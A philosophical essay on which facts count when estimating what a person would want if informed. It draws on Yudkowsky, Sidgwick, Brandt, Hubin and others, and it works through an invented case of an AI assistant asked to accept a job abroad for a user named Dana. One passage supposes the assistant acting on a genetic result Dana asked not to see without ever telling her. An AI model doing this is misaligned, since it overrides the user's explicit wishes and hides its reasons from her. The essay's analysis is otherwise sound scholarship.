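# Which Facts Count When Estimating What a Person Would Want if Informed

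## The informed principal and the choice of what to tell them

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they had a specified set of facts. Doctors, trustees and friends rely on the idea whenever they depart from what someone literally asked for because they think the person would have asked for something else had they known more. Philosophers have used it since the nineteenth century to define what is good for a person, and some writers on AI safety have proposed it as a guide for machines that act on people's behalf. All of them must decide which facts the better-informed person has.

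### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, guessing that it holds the diamond, but the person he asks knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky denies that handing over box A would help Fred, even though it is exactly what he asked for.

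Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and would have been happier with box B. He will predictably wish later that he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. If he had known the answer to a simple factual question, he would have chosen box B.

All four descriptions agree in Fred's case, but they can differ in others, because a choice may change the feelings with which a person later looks back on it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that some conduct makes people desire their lesser good more than their greater, and that a man may live until death "the life of a contented pig" when he might have been something better. His never regretting it does not prove that he chose well. An informed preference is therefore defined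 by the last of Yudkowsky's descriptions, which is what the person would choose if they knew the fact, however they might feel afterwards.

People naturally say "Fred wants box B", although the actual Fred has said he wants box A and only a hypothetical Fred who knows where the diamond is wants box B. According to Yudkowsky, nobody notices the substitution because the informed Fred is so similar to the actual one, and so easy to understand, that speakers skip the step of imagining him. The helper still takes that step. He starts with a model of Fred, changes only its belief about where the diamond is, and works out which box that Fred would choose.

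The later article *normative extrapolated volition*, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, applies the same procedure to a friend's request for orange juice. The refrigerator has none, and you bring lemonade because you suppose your friend would ask for it if they had seen the shelves. Fred's purpose was known, but the friend might be thirsty or might be making an orange cake, for which lemonade is useless. Knowing what is in the refrigerator lets you infer the friend's informed preference only if you also have some view of what the juice was for.

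The *principal* is the person on whose behalf someone else acts, such as Fred, a patient, a client, or the user of an AI assistant. The *information set* is the facts that the helper gives to the imagined, informed version of the principal; Fred's contains one sentence about box B. The principal's *informed preference* is what they would prefer if they had that set. An *end* is something a person wants for its own sake. In the example, the diamond serves as Fred's end, though a real Fred would probably want to sell it or give it to somebody, which would make it a means to some other end.

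On these definitions, a person has a separate informed preference for each information set, so a claim about what Fred would want "if informed" is incomplete until the speaker specifies what he would be informed of. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes actual preferences, which people happen to have, from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and considered judgement, and from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends theories of welfare based on informed preferences and regards those based on ideal preferences as an untenable extreme. He argues that information comes in degrees, and that the amount a preference needs to count as informed may vary with the person and the choice. That seems right, but it leaves a good deal to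 the judgement of whoever makes the estimate.

### Three choices in every estimate

Anyone who estimates what a person would want if informed chooses which facts the imagined person learns, how those facts are presented, and how much the person is allowed to change in learning them. In a case as easy as Fred's, the estimator makes all three choices without noticing.

Fred's helper adds only one fact, the location of the diamond. Other facts might also change Fred's request: the diamond may have a flaw, box A may hold something Fred would like even better, the mine that produced the diamond may have a terrible safety record, or Fred may have taken to diamonds only because his neighbour had one. The story works because the reader supplies an unstated rule that excludes these facts. The same is true of an example in a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, in which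 someone reaches for a glass that they believe contains water but that actually contains bleach. No other fact matters enough to compete with the bleach, so the example gives no guidance about decisions where several facts compete.

A person can also learn the same fact from a sentence, a vivid picture or their own experience. A sentence is enough for the diamond, but not for Sidgwick's example of a man who drinks champagne that he knows is sure to disagree with him. The bad effects, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt", so knowing about them does too little to weaken his desire. The imagined man still drinks if the helper gives him only the sentence, but he may well put the glass down if the helper gives him a realistic foretaste of the next morning. A helper can also bias the result without saying anything false, by describing the hangover vividly and the party only in outline.

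An example in Sobel (2009), *Subjectivism and Idealization*, raises a different problem. Sobel supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it, but has no desire to try it now. An accurate description of the fruit might leave him just as indifferent. The imagined Sobel may have to taste pineapple to want it, and it is open to dispute whether a taste is a piece of information or an experience that affects him in some other way.

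Correcting Fred's mistake changes where he looks for what he wants, but not what he wants. The directions of extrapolation in *normative extrapolated volition* go beyond better information about the world to include more time to consider arguments and a better understanding of oneself, and these can change the want itself. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, convinced of the goodness of his own heart, might change his mind on seeing a printout of his emotions with a lot of bitterness in it. The article also excludes arguments that work by "hacking my brain". This exclusion is reasonable, but it implies that some things that would change a person's mind shouldn't count when estimating what that person wants, and someone has to distinguish them from the things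 that should.

*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) retells an example from the American philosopher Richard Brandt that shows how much this can matter. A Harvard professor is considering a job offer in Los Angeles. He would already prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him. Velleman remarks that this aversion may well be the sort of attitude that Brandt's method, a repeated and vivid confrontation with the facts, would extinguish. The imagined professor goes to Los Angeles if he is allowed to lose the aversion, but may well stay if he must keep it. The facts about Los Angeles do not settle whether to describe the loss as correcting a mistake or as removing a part of him.

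### Why "all the facts" is not an answer

A helper might hope to avoid choosing among facts by giving the imagined person all of them. Full-information theories come close to this. They hold that a person's good is what they would want if they knew everything relevant. They start from the fact that people can get what they want and be no better off, like the woman in Sobel's article who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two of them are incompatible. Sidgwick considered defining a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, the consequences of every course open to him. He called this definition admissible but preferred one that included a dictate of reason. Brandt counted desires as rational if they would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb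 1995). Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt required only established facts, while Sidgwick and Peter Railton required perfect or full information. Railton's version adds a step. In the 1986 passage reproduced in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), an ordinary person A becomes A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment, and the test is what A+ would want A to want in A's own circumstances. Muehlhauser and crazy88 show why the test asks what A+ would advise, using the example of someone who wants to see a film. He should look up the session times, but his fully informed self has no desire to, because he already knows them. Rosati (1995) accordingly calls theories of this family "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

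None of this settles which facts matter. Some of the definitions contain the word "relevant". The economist John Harsanyi wrote of "all the relevant factual information", and the philosopher John Rawls had the person review a plan of life in the light of "all the relevant facts", but neither phrase specifies what makes a fact relevant. Removing the word would not help a helper much, because nobody can go through all the facts. Anyone who tries to work out what Fred would want if he knew everything must still choose which facts to consider, and in practice will consider the ones that already seem important.

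Even sympathetic readers of these theories can end up with different information sets. Railton gives A+ full information about A's psychological constitution and history as well as his circumstances. Sobel says a better-informed desire should count for more because information gives the person a more accurate understanding of what the option would be like. Taken strictly, this reason covers facts about the options but not facts about where the desire came from. Fumagalli reports the objection of two economists, McQuillin and Sugden, that the concept of complete information is "inescapably normative". If they are right, nobody can say when the information is complete without already having a view about what matters in a life, which the theory was supposed to supply. Egonsson, in a book on the full-information account, considers whether an information requirement can be both reasonable and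 neutral to what the person happens to be in a position to know.

Sobel was replying to a more basic complaint, that there is no good reason to consult the informed self at all. David Enoch compares the informed self to a watch with charged batteries. It makes sense to charge them because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if a person's desires are what make things good for them, there seems to be nothing for improved desires to be more accurate about. Sobel replies that a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best has them cleanse their palate between samples so that they know what each flavour is really like. The reply is persuasive on the limited point that a person can be wrong about the thing they want without there being any further fact about what they ought to want.

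An assistant can leave much of that dispute to philosophers. Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish a theory that defines what is of value to someone, which must give a plausible answer in every case, from a technique for finding out what is of value to them, which can be useful without being perfectly accurate. An assistant needs only the technique, but it still has to have a rule for choosing facts, because the technique gives no answer until some facts are in the information set.

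### Dana and the six facts

The following case is invented, and it will serve to compare the rules that people have proposed. Dana has an offer of a job abroad and asks her AI assistant to accept it for her. The assistant can send the acceptance at once. It also knows, or could find out, six things that Dana has not taken into account:

1. The employer may go bankrupt.
2. Daily life there would have a particular character for her: the commute, the winters, the evenings, the company. The assistant can describe all this, but it cannot have her live it in advance.
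3. Living there changes what people value. Those who stay for some years tend to care about different things from the ones they cared about when they arrived.
4. Her wish to go grew out of rivalry with her sister.
5. A genetic test has produced a result about her, which she asked not to see.
6. There is an argument about what makes a life go well that she has never heard and might find convincing. An argument is not a fact in the ordinary sense, though it may be a fact that this one would persuade her.

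The assistant can include or leave out each of the six items, which gives sixty-four possible information sets. It also has to decide how vividly to describe the winters and how far the imagined Dana may differ from the real one. If it leaves out all six items, the informed Dana is the same as the real Dana, and she wants what she asked for.

After estimating what Dana would want, the assistant still has to decide what to do. Yudkowsky's list of options for Fred's helper includes advising him to ask for box B, opening both boxes in front of him, handing him box B, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Dana's assistant could accept the job, hold the message back, ask her a question or tell her something. It doesn't have to tell the real Dana everything it tells the imagined one. It could work out what Dana would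 want if she had read the genetic result, act on the answer and never mention the result. But if it suddenly balked at sending a simple acceptance, she might get a fair idea of what the result was.

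## Facts about means and facts that change ends

The possible bankruptcy of Dana's employer is the easiest of her six facts to handle. Like the news about Fred's diamond, it affects whether she will get what she wants but doesn't change what she wants. A formula from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, represents these two things with different numbers.

To use it, a person lists the states the world might be in, gives each a probability (P), and puts a number on how much they want the outcome an act would have in that state. This number is the outcome's utility (U). The expected utility of the act is then

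EU(act) = P(state 1) × U(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × U(outcome in state 2) + …

In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) give the example of a student with a 40 per cent chance of getting into a university. Getting in is worth 20 and a wasted application is worth -10, so applying is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (-10) = 2. Not applying is worth 0, so the student should apply.

Suppose the job is worth 10 to Dana if the firm survives and -20 if it fails, declining is worth 0, and she puts the chance of failure at 0.2. Accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (-20) = 4, so she accepts. The assistant then finds a report on the firm's debts that raises the chance of failure to 0.6. Accepting is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (-20) = -8, so she declines. With these utilities, she should accept only if the chance of failure is below one third.

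If the chance is again 0.2 but Dana comes to care much less about the career, so that success is worth 2, accepting is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (-20) = -2.4, and she declines again. The report on the debts is a *means fact*, which alters the probabilities by changing what a person believes will achieve their ends, without changing the ends themselves. An *end-changing fact* would, once taken in, change what the person wants for its own sake, and so alters the utilities.

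| Dana's state of mind | Chance of failure | Value of success | Value of failure | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When she makes the request | 0.2 | 10 | -20 | 4 |
| After the report on the debts | 0.6 | 10 | -20 | -8 |
| After she loses interest in the career | 0.2 | 2 | -20 | -2.4 |
| After she comes to dread failure more | 0.2 | 10 | -80 | -8 |
| If she knew of the debts but longed for the job | 0.6 | 40 | -20 | 4 |

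Someone who knows only that Dana has declined cannot tell whether she learned something or changed what she wants. Knowing how strongly she rejects the job would not help either, because a greater dread of failure can also lower the value of accepting to exactly -8, without any news about the firm. It might help to see her choose between the same post at a firm that cannot fail and a job at home that she valued at 5. If she has only learned about the debts, she will take the secure post, which is still worth 10 to her. If she has lost interest in the career, she will stay at home. But this test works only if the job at home is still worth 5 to her, and neither of her choices shows whether it is.

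In the last row of the table, Dana's request fits equally well whether she has never heard of the debts or knows all about them and wants the job enough to take the risk. If she does know, an assistant that assumes she doesn't will turn down a job she had good reason to accept. Before the assistant adds any fact to the imagined Dana, it needs to know what the real Dana already believes, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

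The number 10 sums up everything Dana expects from success, including the salary and the evenings, so it isn't itself an end. If she learns that rent will use up the salary, the 10 will fall even though what she wants hasn't changed. To treat the rent as a means fact, the assistant has to split "success" into success with money left over and success without, and then change the chances of each. A change in the utilities is necessarily a change in her ends only when the outcomes are detailed enough to include everything she cares about.

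### Correcting beliefs and keeping ends

On the strictest view, the imagined person learns only facts about means. The helper corrects the principal's beliefs about what will achieve their ends, but judges the options by the principal's current ends.

The rule comes from David Hume. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) quotes a passage of the *Treatise of Human Nature* in which Hume says that a passion is unreasonable only when a false judgement accompanies it, and that even then the fault lies in the judgement. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) illustrates the two kinds of judgement Hume had in mind. A man may want to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires, which is a mistake about what exists. Or he may refuse to stand near a precipice because he thinks the edge is likely to turn to whipped cream, which is a mistake about what would happen.

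Hubin calls a desire basic if no other desire motivates it, as is normally true of wanting a drink of water. Wanting to turn on the tap depends on wanting the drink, and only dependent desires can be irrational in Hume's way. He then describes a friend who knows little about finance, wants only to make money on the stock market, and believes that shares in a company called Megamotors are a good investment. Hubin knows the shares are about to crash. He says it would be perverse to tell her to buy them because she believes in them, since she came for advice on achieving her ends, not on doing what she thinks will achieve them. He calls an evaluation "hybrid" if it uses the person's own desires but corrects her beliefs. He thinks most rational advice is of this kind, and Fred's helper arrived at box B this way.

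According to Hubin, the friend shouldn't buy the shares because they are a bad means to the money she wants, not because she would stop wanting them if she knew the facts. The two explanations lead to different advice when a fact would remove a desire without showing that it was a mistake. A man who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he dwelt on where tripe comes from. You might no longer want to spend your life with someone if you knew every thought they had ever had. Hubin sees no reason in either case to give up the dinner or the marriage, because squeamishness or insecurity may explain the loss of desire.

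So a helper who follows the strict rule works out what would serve the principal's ends, rather than simply predicting how the principal would react to the news. In an example of Hubin's, an act would bring about exactly what a person wants, with no drawbacks, but because of an oddity of her nervous system, even vivid awareness of this would never make her want to do it. Hubin thinks she still has a reason to do it. A helper would reach that conclusion by working from her ends, but not by predicting her reactions.

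Under this rule, Dana's assistant includes the risk of bankruptcy and leaves out the argument about what makes a life go well. It includes the length of the commute if a long commute would frustrate one of her ends. It would also have to include the genetic result if that affected, say, whether she could get medical care abroad, because the rule doesn't exempt facts she asked not to see. If living there would change her values, the assistant may count this as a consequence of going, but it judges that change by the values she has now.

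The rule will appeal to anyone who distrusts the idealized versions of themselves that full-information theories consult. In informal notes on changes of values, Brewer says she shares this distrust and doubts she would choose to immediately become the person she will be after her values change. She still lists better information among the changes that a nervous person can endorse.

### Mistaken wants and divided concepts

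The rule is easy to apply when the helper can tell which wants depend on which beliefs. Hubin discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a woman wants a saucer of mud. If she wants it because she thinks holding it will protect her from poltergeists, she will stop wanting it once she learns that poltergeists don't exist. If she wants it because it comes from her family's land, the helper should check where it came from. If she wants it for no further reason, there is no belief to correct, and Hubin holds that she has a reason to hold a saucer of mud even if nobody else understands why she wants to.

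People want many things for more than one reason. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a citizen who prefers democracy for its own sake and also because he thinks it reduces corruption. If he learned that it doesn't, he would lose one of his reasons but still prefer democracy. They also compare two religious believers. One obeys God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands what is good, while the other does good because she wants to obey God. The two may behave identically all their lives, but if both became convinced that God did not exist, only the first would still have her reason to do good.

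Dana may have wanted to live in this city because she wrongly believed that her grandmother grew up there. If that is still why she wants it, the rule removes the desire. But after years of reading about the city, she may want to live there for its own sake. Hubin allows for this when he imagines someone so conditioned by cool drinks that she now has a basic desire to turn on taps. Whether a desire is basic depends on how it relates to the person's other current desires, so its history doesn't matter under the strict rule, though it does under other tests of relevance. The assistant could ask Dana whether she would still want to live in the city if her grandmother had come from somewhere else. Her answer would be good evidence, though she would be guessing about herself.

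A harder case arises when someone learns what their end consists in. Suppose a patient wants to be healthy and thinks that being healthy is the same thing as being thin. A doctor who corrects him changes his belief about what health is, not about what causes it. Brewer places "conceptual clarification" between the correction of ordinary beliefs and deep changes of value. It happens when you care about something, discover that you were confused about what it covers, and find that what you value has shifted.

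Whether the doctor has supplied a means fact depends on what the patient values. If he wants health, whatever that turns out to be, her news lowers the probability that a future in which he is thin is one he wants. If he wants to be thin and merely calls it health, the news gives him no reason to want anything else. A patient who would accept a blood test as evidence against his own idea of his health probably wants health itself. No such test exists for success or independence, and Dana's own idea of them may partly determine what they are for her.

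*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, proposes that new theories about what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. A species that valued warmth for its own sake should go on valuing it after learning that heat is a form of kinetic energy. The article offers this as a norm, not a prediction about what people will do. A contribution to the LessWrong discussion *which values are stable under ontology* adds that when people discovered they were collections of atoms and not immortal souls, they revised their idea of what a person is but went on valuing people. The default works well where the old concept has one obvious successor.

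A single concept sometimes turns out to cover two things. Suppose someone likes heat in the mouth and has never noticed that the word "heat" covers both spiciness and high temperature. Once they notice, they could value the spice, the temperature, both or neither, and their old want doesn't determine which. Strohmaier and Messerli consider the general problem of a person whose options turn out to contain finer ones. For a rational person, they are inclined to accept the decision theorist Richard Bradley's principle of minimal change. Under this principle, discovering that your categories were too coarse does not by itself give you a reason to change your attitude to the coarse options.

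The principle gives the helper only limited guidance. In the version of decision theory that Bradley uses, the value of a coarse option is the average of the values of the finer options inside it, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose "something hot" was worth 10, and half of all hot dishes are cold but spicy while the other half are mild but steaming. The two finer values must then average 10, but each could be 10, or either one could be 20 and the other 0. They can't both be 0, so a complete loss of interest in heat counts as a change of end. But the principle doesn't settle whether the helper should bring the spicy dish or the steaming one.

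The helper could ask which of the two this person would have come to like if they had known the difference from the start, or could give some weight to each. These methods may give different answers, and correcting anyone's beliefs wouldn't settle which to use. Dana could be in the same position if she wants independence and has never distinguished earning her own living from being out of reach of her family's opinions. A better-paid job in her home town would let her earn her own living, while a cheap year abroad would put her out of reach of her family's opinions.

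### Whether anyone can draw the line

The strict rule depends on a distinction between learning about means and changing ends. Strohmaier and Messerli draw it by separating derived preferences, which rest on other preferences, from fundamental ones, which don't. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will come to prefer the left one on learning that it has the winning number. This preference is derived, because it rests on an unchanged preference for winning. Strohmaier and Messerli contrast this case with that of a sociable person who loses their taste for company after reading in a letter that someone they loved has died. The letter contains information, but it doesn't show that company was a poor way of getting anything else. It changes a fundamental preference through its effect on the reader.

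The distinction therefore concerns how a fact has its effect, and the same fact can have an effect in both ways. A report on the employer's debts might include interviews with staff who lost their savings when its last venture collapsed. It could raise Dana's estimate of the risk and also permanently end her ambition. Under the strict rule, an estimate of what she would want if informed includes the higher risk but keeps her ambition as it was.

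Bradley doubts that people have any preferences that no new information would change. They want wealth and health, but not if these would make others envious enough to kill them, and even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli accept the examples but reply that a preference can be fundamental even if new information would change it, as long as no other preference supports it. They also argue that some preferences must be fundamental, since otherwise every chain of support would be either circular or infinite, and a finite brain could not store an infinite chain. This argument gives a good reason to think that Dana has ends, but her assistant can't use it to find out what they are.

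The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued the opposite in 1977, claiming that basic tastes never change. On their account, people who gave up the shoulder pads of the 1980s had always wanted social distinction, and shoulder pads had stopped providing it. If this were true of everything, no facts would change people's ends, and there would be nothing for the strict rule to exclude. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that models with fixed tastes and models with changing ones can often fit the same behaviour, so the choice between them has to rest on other grounds. Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by a stable demand for "euphoria", but heroin interferes with the nervous system, where preferences presumably reside, so it plausibly changes them.

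Dietrich and List examine the general method behind such explanations, which is to describe outcomes so finely that every change of preference can be treated as a change in belief about which outcome to expect. They find several problems with it. A person who learns in the standard way must already have given each outcome some probability, so she can never discover a possibility that had not occurred to her. Because learning rules possibilities out, the method also has trouble explaining someone who switches back and forth. It has similar trouble with a man fighting an addiction to alcohol who avoids a bar because he foresees that he would prefer to drink once inside, though he expects to learn nothing about wine there. The method also requires people to hold beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of finely described outcomes.

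Dietrich and List (2011) offer an alternative in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*. They point out that buyers turned away from large cars although everyone had always known how much petrol these used. In their model, an option has several dimensions, only some of which matter to a person at a given time, and its utility is the sum of its values on the dimensions that matter. Information still changes the probabilities in the usual way, so one formula can represent both kinds of change.

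Dana's numbers fit this model. Suppose that success is worth 10 to her while she is thinking only of her career. She has always known how far the job is from her family, so she learns nothing new when, one evening, the distance begins to matter to her. It has a value of -8, so success is now worth 10 - 8 = 2. If the firm failed she would come straight home, so failure is still worth -20. Accepting is now worth -2.4.

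Dana's preference between the jobs has changed, but Dietrich and List suppose that a deeper ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed while her attention moves among the properties. They also allow a second reading, on which her preferences over the options as she perceives them are stable and only her perception has changed. They say psychology may have to decide between the two readings. Strohmaier and Messerli count the deeper ranking as a preference too, and conclude that nothing fundamental has changed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise finds the model close to a standard method of decision analysis that treats combinations of properties as the ultimate objects of preference. These accounts describe the same event, so whether Dana's ends have changed depends on which ranking one calls her ends.

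When an assistant imagines an informed Dana, it would be safer to leave her attention where the real Dana's was when she made the request, and to mention to the real Dana anything she seems to have lost sight of. A defender of the strict rule might let the assistant remind the imagined Dana of her family, on the grounds that she cared about them all along, so the reminder corrects her view of the job without changing her ends. But the same reasoning would let the assistant remind her of her career instead, and no fact about means determines which of them she ought to be thinking about.

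The defender has a better reply to the problem of telling the two kinds of change apart, which is that the assistant makes the change itself. It raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, and leaves the utilities alone. Economists who study people's purchases have to work out afterwards what changed. The assistant's starting numbers may be wrong, but there is no doubt about which of them it altered.

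The disputed cases do not cast doubt on the plain ones. The risk of bankruptcy is a means fact on every account here, and a cautious assistant could count facts of that kind and ask Dana about the rest. This seems the most reasonable way to apply the rule, though it has a drawback where a concept has split. Strohmaier and Messerli think it quite plausible that describing someone's options in finer detail can change what they fundamentally prefer. If the assistant asks Dana which kind of independence she meant, she may form a preference while answering that she did not have when she asked it to accept the job.

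## Counting a fact as relevant when it would change the desire

Richard Brandt thought that facts could discredit a person's ends as well as their choice of means. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he distinguished two standards for actions. An action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would do it with their present desires and the best beliefs they could have, which is close to the means-only rule. As Hubin explains, Brandt called an action fully rational only if the desires behind it were rational too. A desire is rational if it would survive a thorough confrontation with the facts, and a fact is relevant if it would affect the desire. An assistant could use this test of relevance and give the imagined principal every fact that would change what they want.

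### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt called this four-step confrontation "cognitive psychotherapy", though it doesn't require a therapist. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett quotes Brandt's description of it as confronting desires with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time".

The person starts from the available information. Brandt's book, as quoted by Velleman, says this consists of "the propositions accepted by the science of" the person's own day, "factual propositions justified by publicly accessible evidence", and "the principles of logic". Information can be available in this sense to someone who has never come across it, but a truth that scientists will discover next century is not available to anyone now. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) raise the objection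 that undiscovered truths might also count against a desire. This objection matters for defining a person's good, but not for making an estimate today, because nobody can include a fact that hasn't been discovered.

The second step is to select the relevant items. According to Velleman, Brandt counts an item as relevant if it would have "a specific effect" on the person's desires, meaning an effect that falls only on particular desires and is due to the content of the information. If Dana recited a railway timetable whenever she thought about the job abroad, boredom might wear down her wish to go. The timetable would still not be relevant, because any other dull text would have done the same. A report on the firm's debts is relevant if it weakens her wish because of what she learns from it about the firm.

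The person then represents each relevant item to themselves, vividly and more than once. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, "ideally vivid" means that the person is alert, takes in plenty of detail and has no doubt that the information is true. The appropriate time is presumably when the person is thinking about what they want, since a fact that comes to mind only at other times is unlikely to affect the desire. Brandt also excluded some influences, which Sennett lists as the prestige of another person, evaluative language, external reward or punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. So Dana's assistant may have her picture the winters in detail, but may not call them dismal.

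In the last step, a desire counts as rational if it would survive the procedure or if the procedure would produce it, and irrational if it could not survive. Hubin's example is wanting children, which would be irrational if the desire could not survive repeated, vivid thoughts of dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles. He adds that there is something to say on the other side.

### Facts about where a desire came from

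Brandt expected some desires to fail because of how people acquire them. Adrian Piper sets out Brandt's theory of learning in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. People come to like a neutral thing because it has accompanied something pleasant, and to dislike a pleasant thing when something unpleasant has repeatedly accompanied the thought of it. These likes and dislikes then spread to whatever seems similar. Desires can fade in corresponding ways, and the most important for Brandt was discrimination, in which people remind themselves how one thing differs from others that resemble it.

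Piper describes four kinds of desire that Brandt thought would fail. The first rests on false beliefs, such as wanting to become a stockbroker to satisfy one's parents, who actually care more about their child's happiness than about financial security. The second comes from advertising or the surrounding culture rather than experience, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that would in fact be satisfying. The third comes from generalizing from an untypical example, as when one bite makes someone afraid of all dogs. The fourth results from severe deprivation early in life. Someone who grew up poor may develop a drive to accumulate wealth, and someone who was neglected as a child may develop a drive for recognition.

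The would-be stockbroker has made a mistake about means, which the strict rule could already correct. In the other three cases the person may want or dislike the thing for its own sake, so the facts would change an end. Brandt later drew up a longer list of faults. His abstract, printed in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998), adds the influence of a passing motivational state, the suggestions of teachers, and a failure to notice unpleasant facts about the thing desired. The later list has no separate entry for early deprivation.

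Accidents of personal history help shape almost everything people want. Piper describes an adult who as an infant associated condensed milk with being cared for, and who now craves it so much that he neglects his friends. Brandt would call the craving irrational, because friendship can also meet the need for care. But a person who loves Christmas carols probably acquired that taste by association too. Brandt saw that if a desire were irrational whenever reminders of its history could conceivably weaken it, nearly all learned desires would be irrational, including affection for one's mother. He therefore called a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders "would actually diminish it".

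Piper replies that this is no distinction, because what *would* happen under certain conditions is still only something we conceive of. But the two seem different, since a wine glass dropped on a kitchen floor would shatter, while a rubber ball only conceivably could. Piper's stronger point is that if the actual result of the procedure is what counts, nobody can tell which desires are rational until people have gone through it. An assistant can't put the real Dana through months of reminders, so it has to predict how they would affect her.

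Dana's wish to go abroad grew out of rivalry with her sister. Suppose the assistant can establish this from old messages, which show that she first talked about leaving the week her sister was promoted. To apply Brandt's test, it imagines Dana recalling this each time she thinks about the job, along with how working in another country differs from her childhood contests. In the earlier example, success was worth 10 to her, failure -20, and the chance of failure was 0.2. If the reminders lowered the value of success to 5, accepting would be worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (-20) = 0, and she would be indifferent. If they lowered it any further, she would decline, even if she still had some wish to go.

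The reminders might instead have no effect, or strengthen the desire. Piper doubts that reflecting on a poor childhood makes people stop wanting to be rich. It may give them a reason to congratulate themselves, or the desire may be too much a part of their character to remove. Dana might enjoy the thought of finally overtaking her sister and want the job more. The origin of her wish would then still be relevant by Brandt's test, and it would count in favour of going.

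The same difficulty arises with the campaigner who wants green shoes banned until he sees a record of his bitterness towards the people who wear them. The record contains no information about shoes, but if it weakens his wish for a ban, it is relevant by Brandt's test. It could weaken that wish in several ways. He may have taken his indignation as a sign that green shoes do harm, and now trust that sign less. He may also care about not making laws out of spite, and see that the campaign conflicts with that aim. Or he may just feel ashamed and lose heart, while still believing that the shoes are harmful and that a ban would be right. The record gives him a reason to reconsider in the first two cases but not in the third, and Brandt's test cannot distinguish them because it depends only on the record's effect on his desire.

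### Desires that facts fail to move, and desires they move too far

Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, accuses Brandt of defining relevance in a circle. Information is relevant if it affects a desire, and it will affect the desire if it is relevant. Piper's example is a wish for alcoholic oblivion. If reading in a medical journal about what alcohol does to the liver has no effect on the wish, the state of the liver is irrelevant to it, however pertinent it seems to an onlooker. If no information affects the wish, none is relevant, and the wish is rational no matter what it is for.

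The charge of circularity is not quite right, because one can find out whether a fact affects a desire without already knowing whether the fact is relevant. Brandt could also reply that reading an article falls well short of representing the facts to oneself repeatedly and vividly. But Sennett considers an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends to drink and still drinks. Insisting that he has not fully appreciated the facts would be speculation, or would assume what Brandt needs to prove. Brandt himself accepted that some desires, learned firmly at an early age, may resist every attempt to extinguish them, and that such desires are rational by his definition.

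Piper's example does show that the test cannot be used to criticize anyone for ignoring a fact. Under the test, oddly, the less a principal responds to evidence, the fewer facts an assistant has to consider. The strict rule does better here because, if the drinker wants to live a long time, the facts about his liver are relevant to that goal whether or not he reacts to them.

Sennett suggests that Brandt went wrong by allowing only two verdicts. One could instead call a desire irrational if the procedure would weaken it, rational if the procedure would create or strengthen it, and neither if the procedure would leave it unchanged. The alcoholic's craving would then count as neither. This is better than calling it rational, but it still seems too weak a verdict on the craving.

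A test based on effects also has trouble with people who react too much. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard argued from cases in which dwelling vividly on true facts distorts what a person wants. A dinner guest who kept picturing the digestion going on around the table might lose a harmless desire to eat in company, despite learning nothing bad about the other guests. An official who has never taken a bribe might be tempted to take one if he spent every evening imagining, accurately and in detail, what the money would buy. By Brandt's test, his honesty would be irrational if it rested on an aversion that those evenings would remove.

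Brandt's requirement that the effect be due to the content of the information doesn't exclude these cases. The guest's disgust is due to what he is thinking about, and so is the official's greed. The requirement does help with part of another objection. Hubin supposes that vivid awareness of all the relevant facts triggers an electrochemical state in the brain. If that state destroyed the capacity to desire anything, the effect would be too general to count. If it caused a bizarre and unrelated desire, Brandt would have to say that the content of the facts had not produced it. But content can produce a desire without giving any reason for it. Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it *would*.

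Piper makes a similar distinction by comparing Brandt with John Stuart Mill, who held that people acquainted with two pleasures can tell which is higher. The informed person's choice could be what makes a pleasure higher, or it could be evidence that the pleasure was already higher, since an informed person is better able to recognize this. Piper thinks that Mill intended the second reading and that Brandt chose the first. Brandt therefore didn't have to say which desires should survive the test, but he also couldn't call any desire that survived it mistaken.

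There is another reason to doubt that when a desire fails under the procedure, this shows that anything is wrong with it. Sennett points out that drugs and conditioning can also change desires, and nobody infers from this that the desires were chemical or behavioural errors. Drugs can change beliefs too, but they do so by disrupting the normal way people form them. Brandt would need an argument that repeated confrontation with facts does not disrupt desires in the same way.

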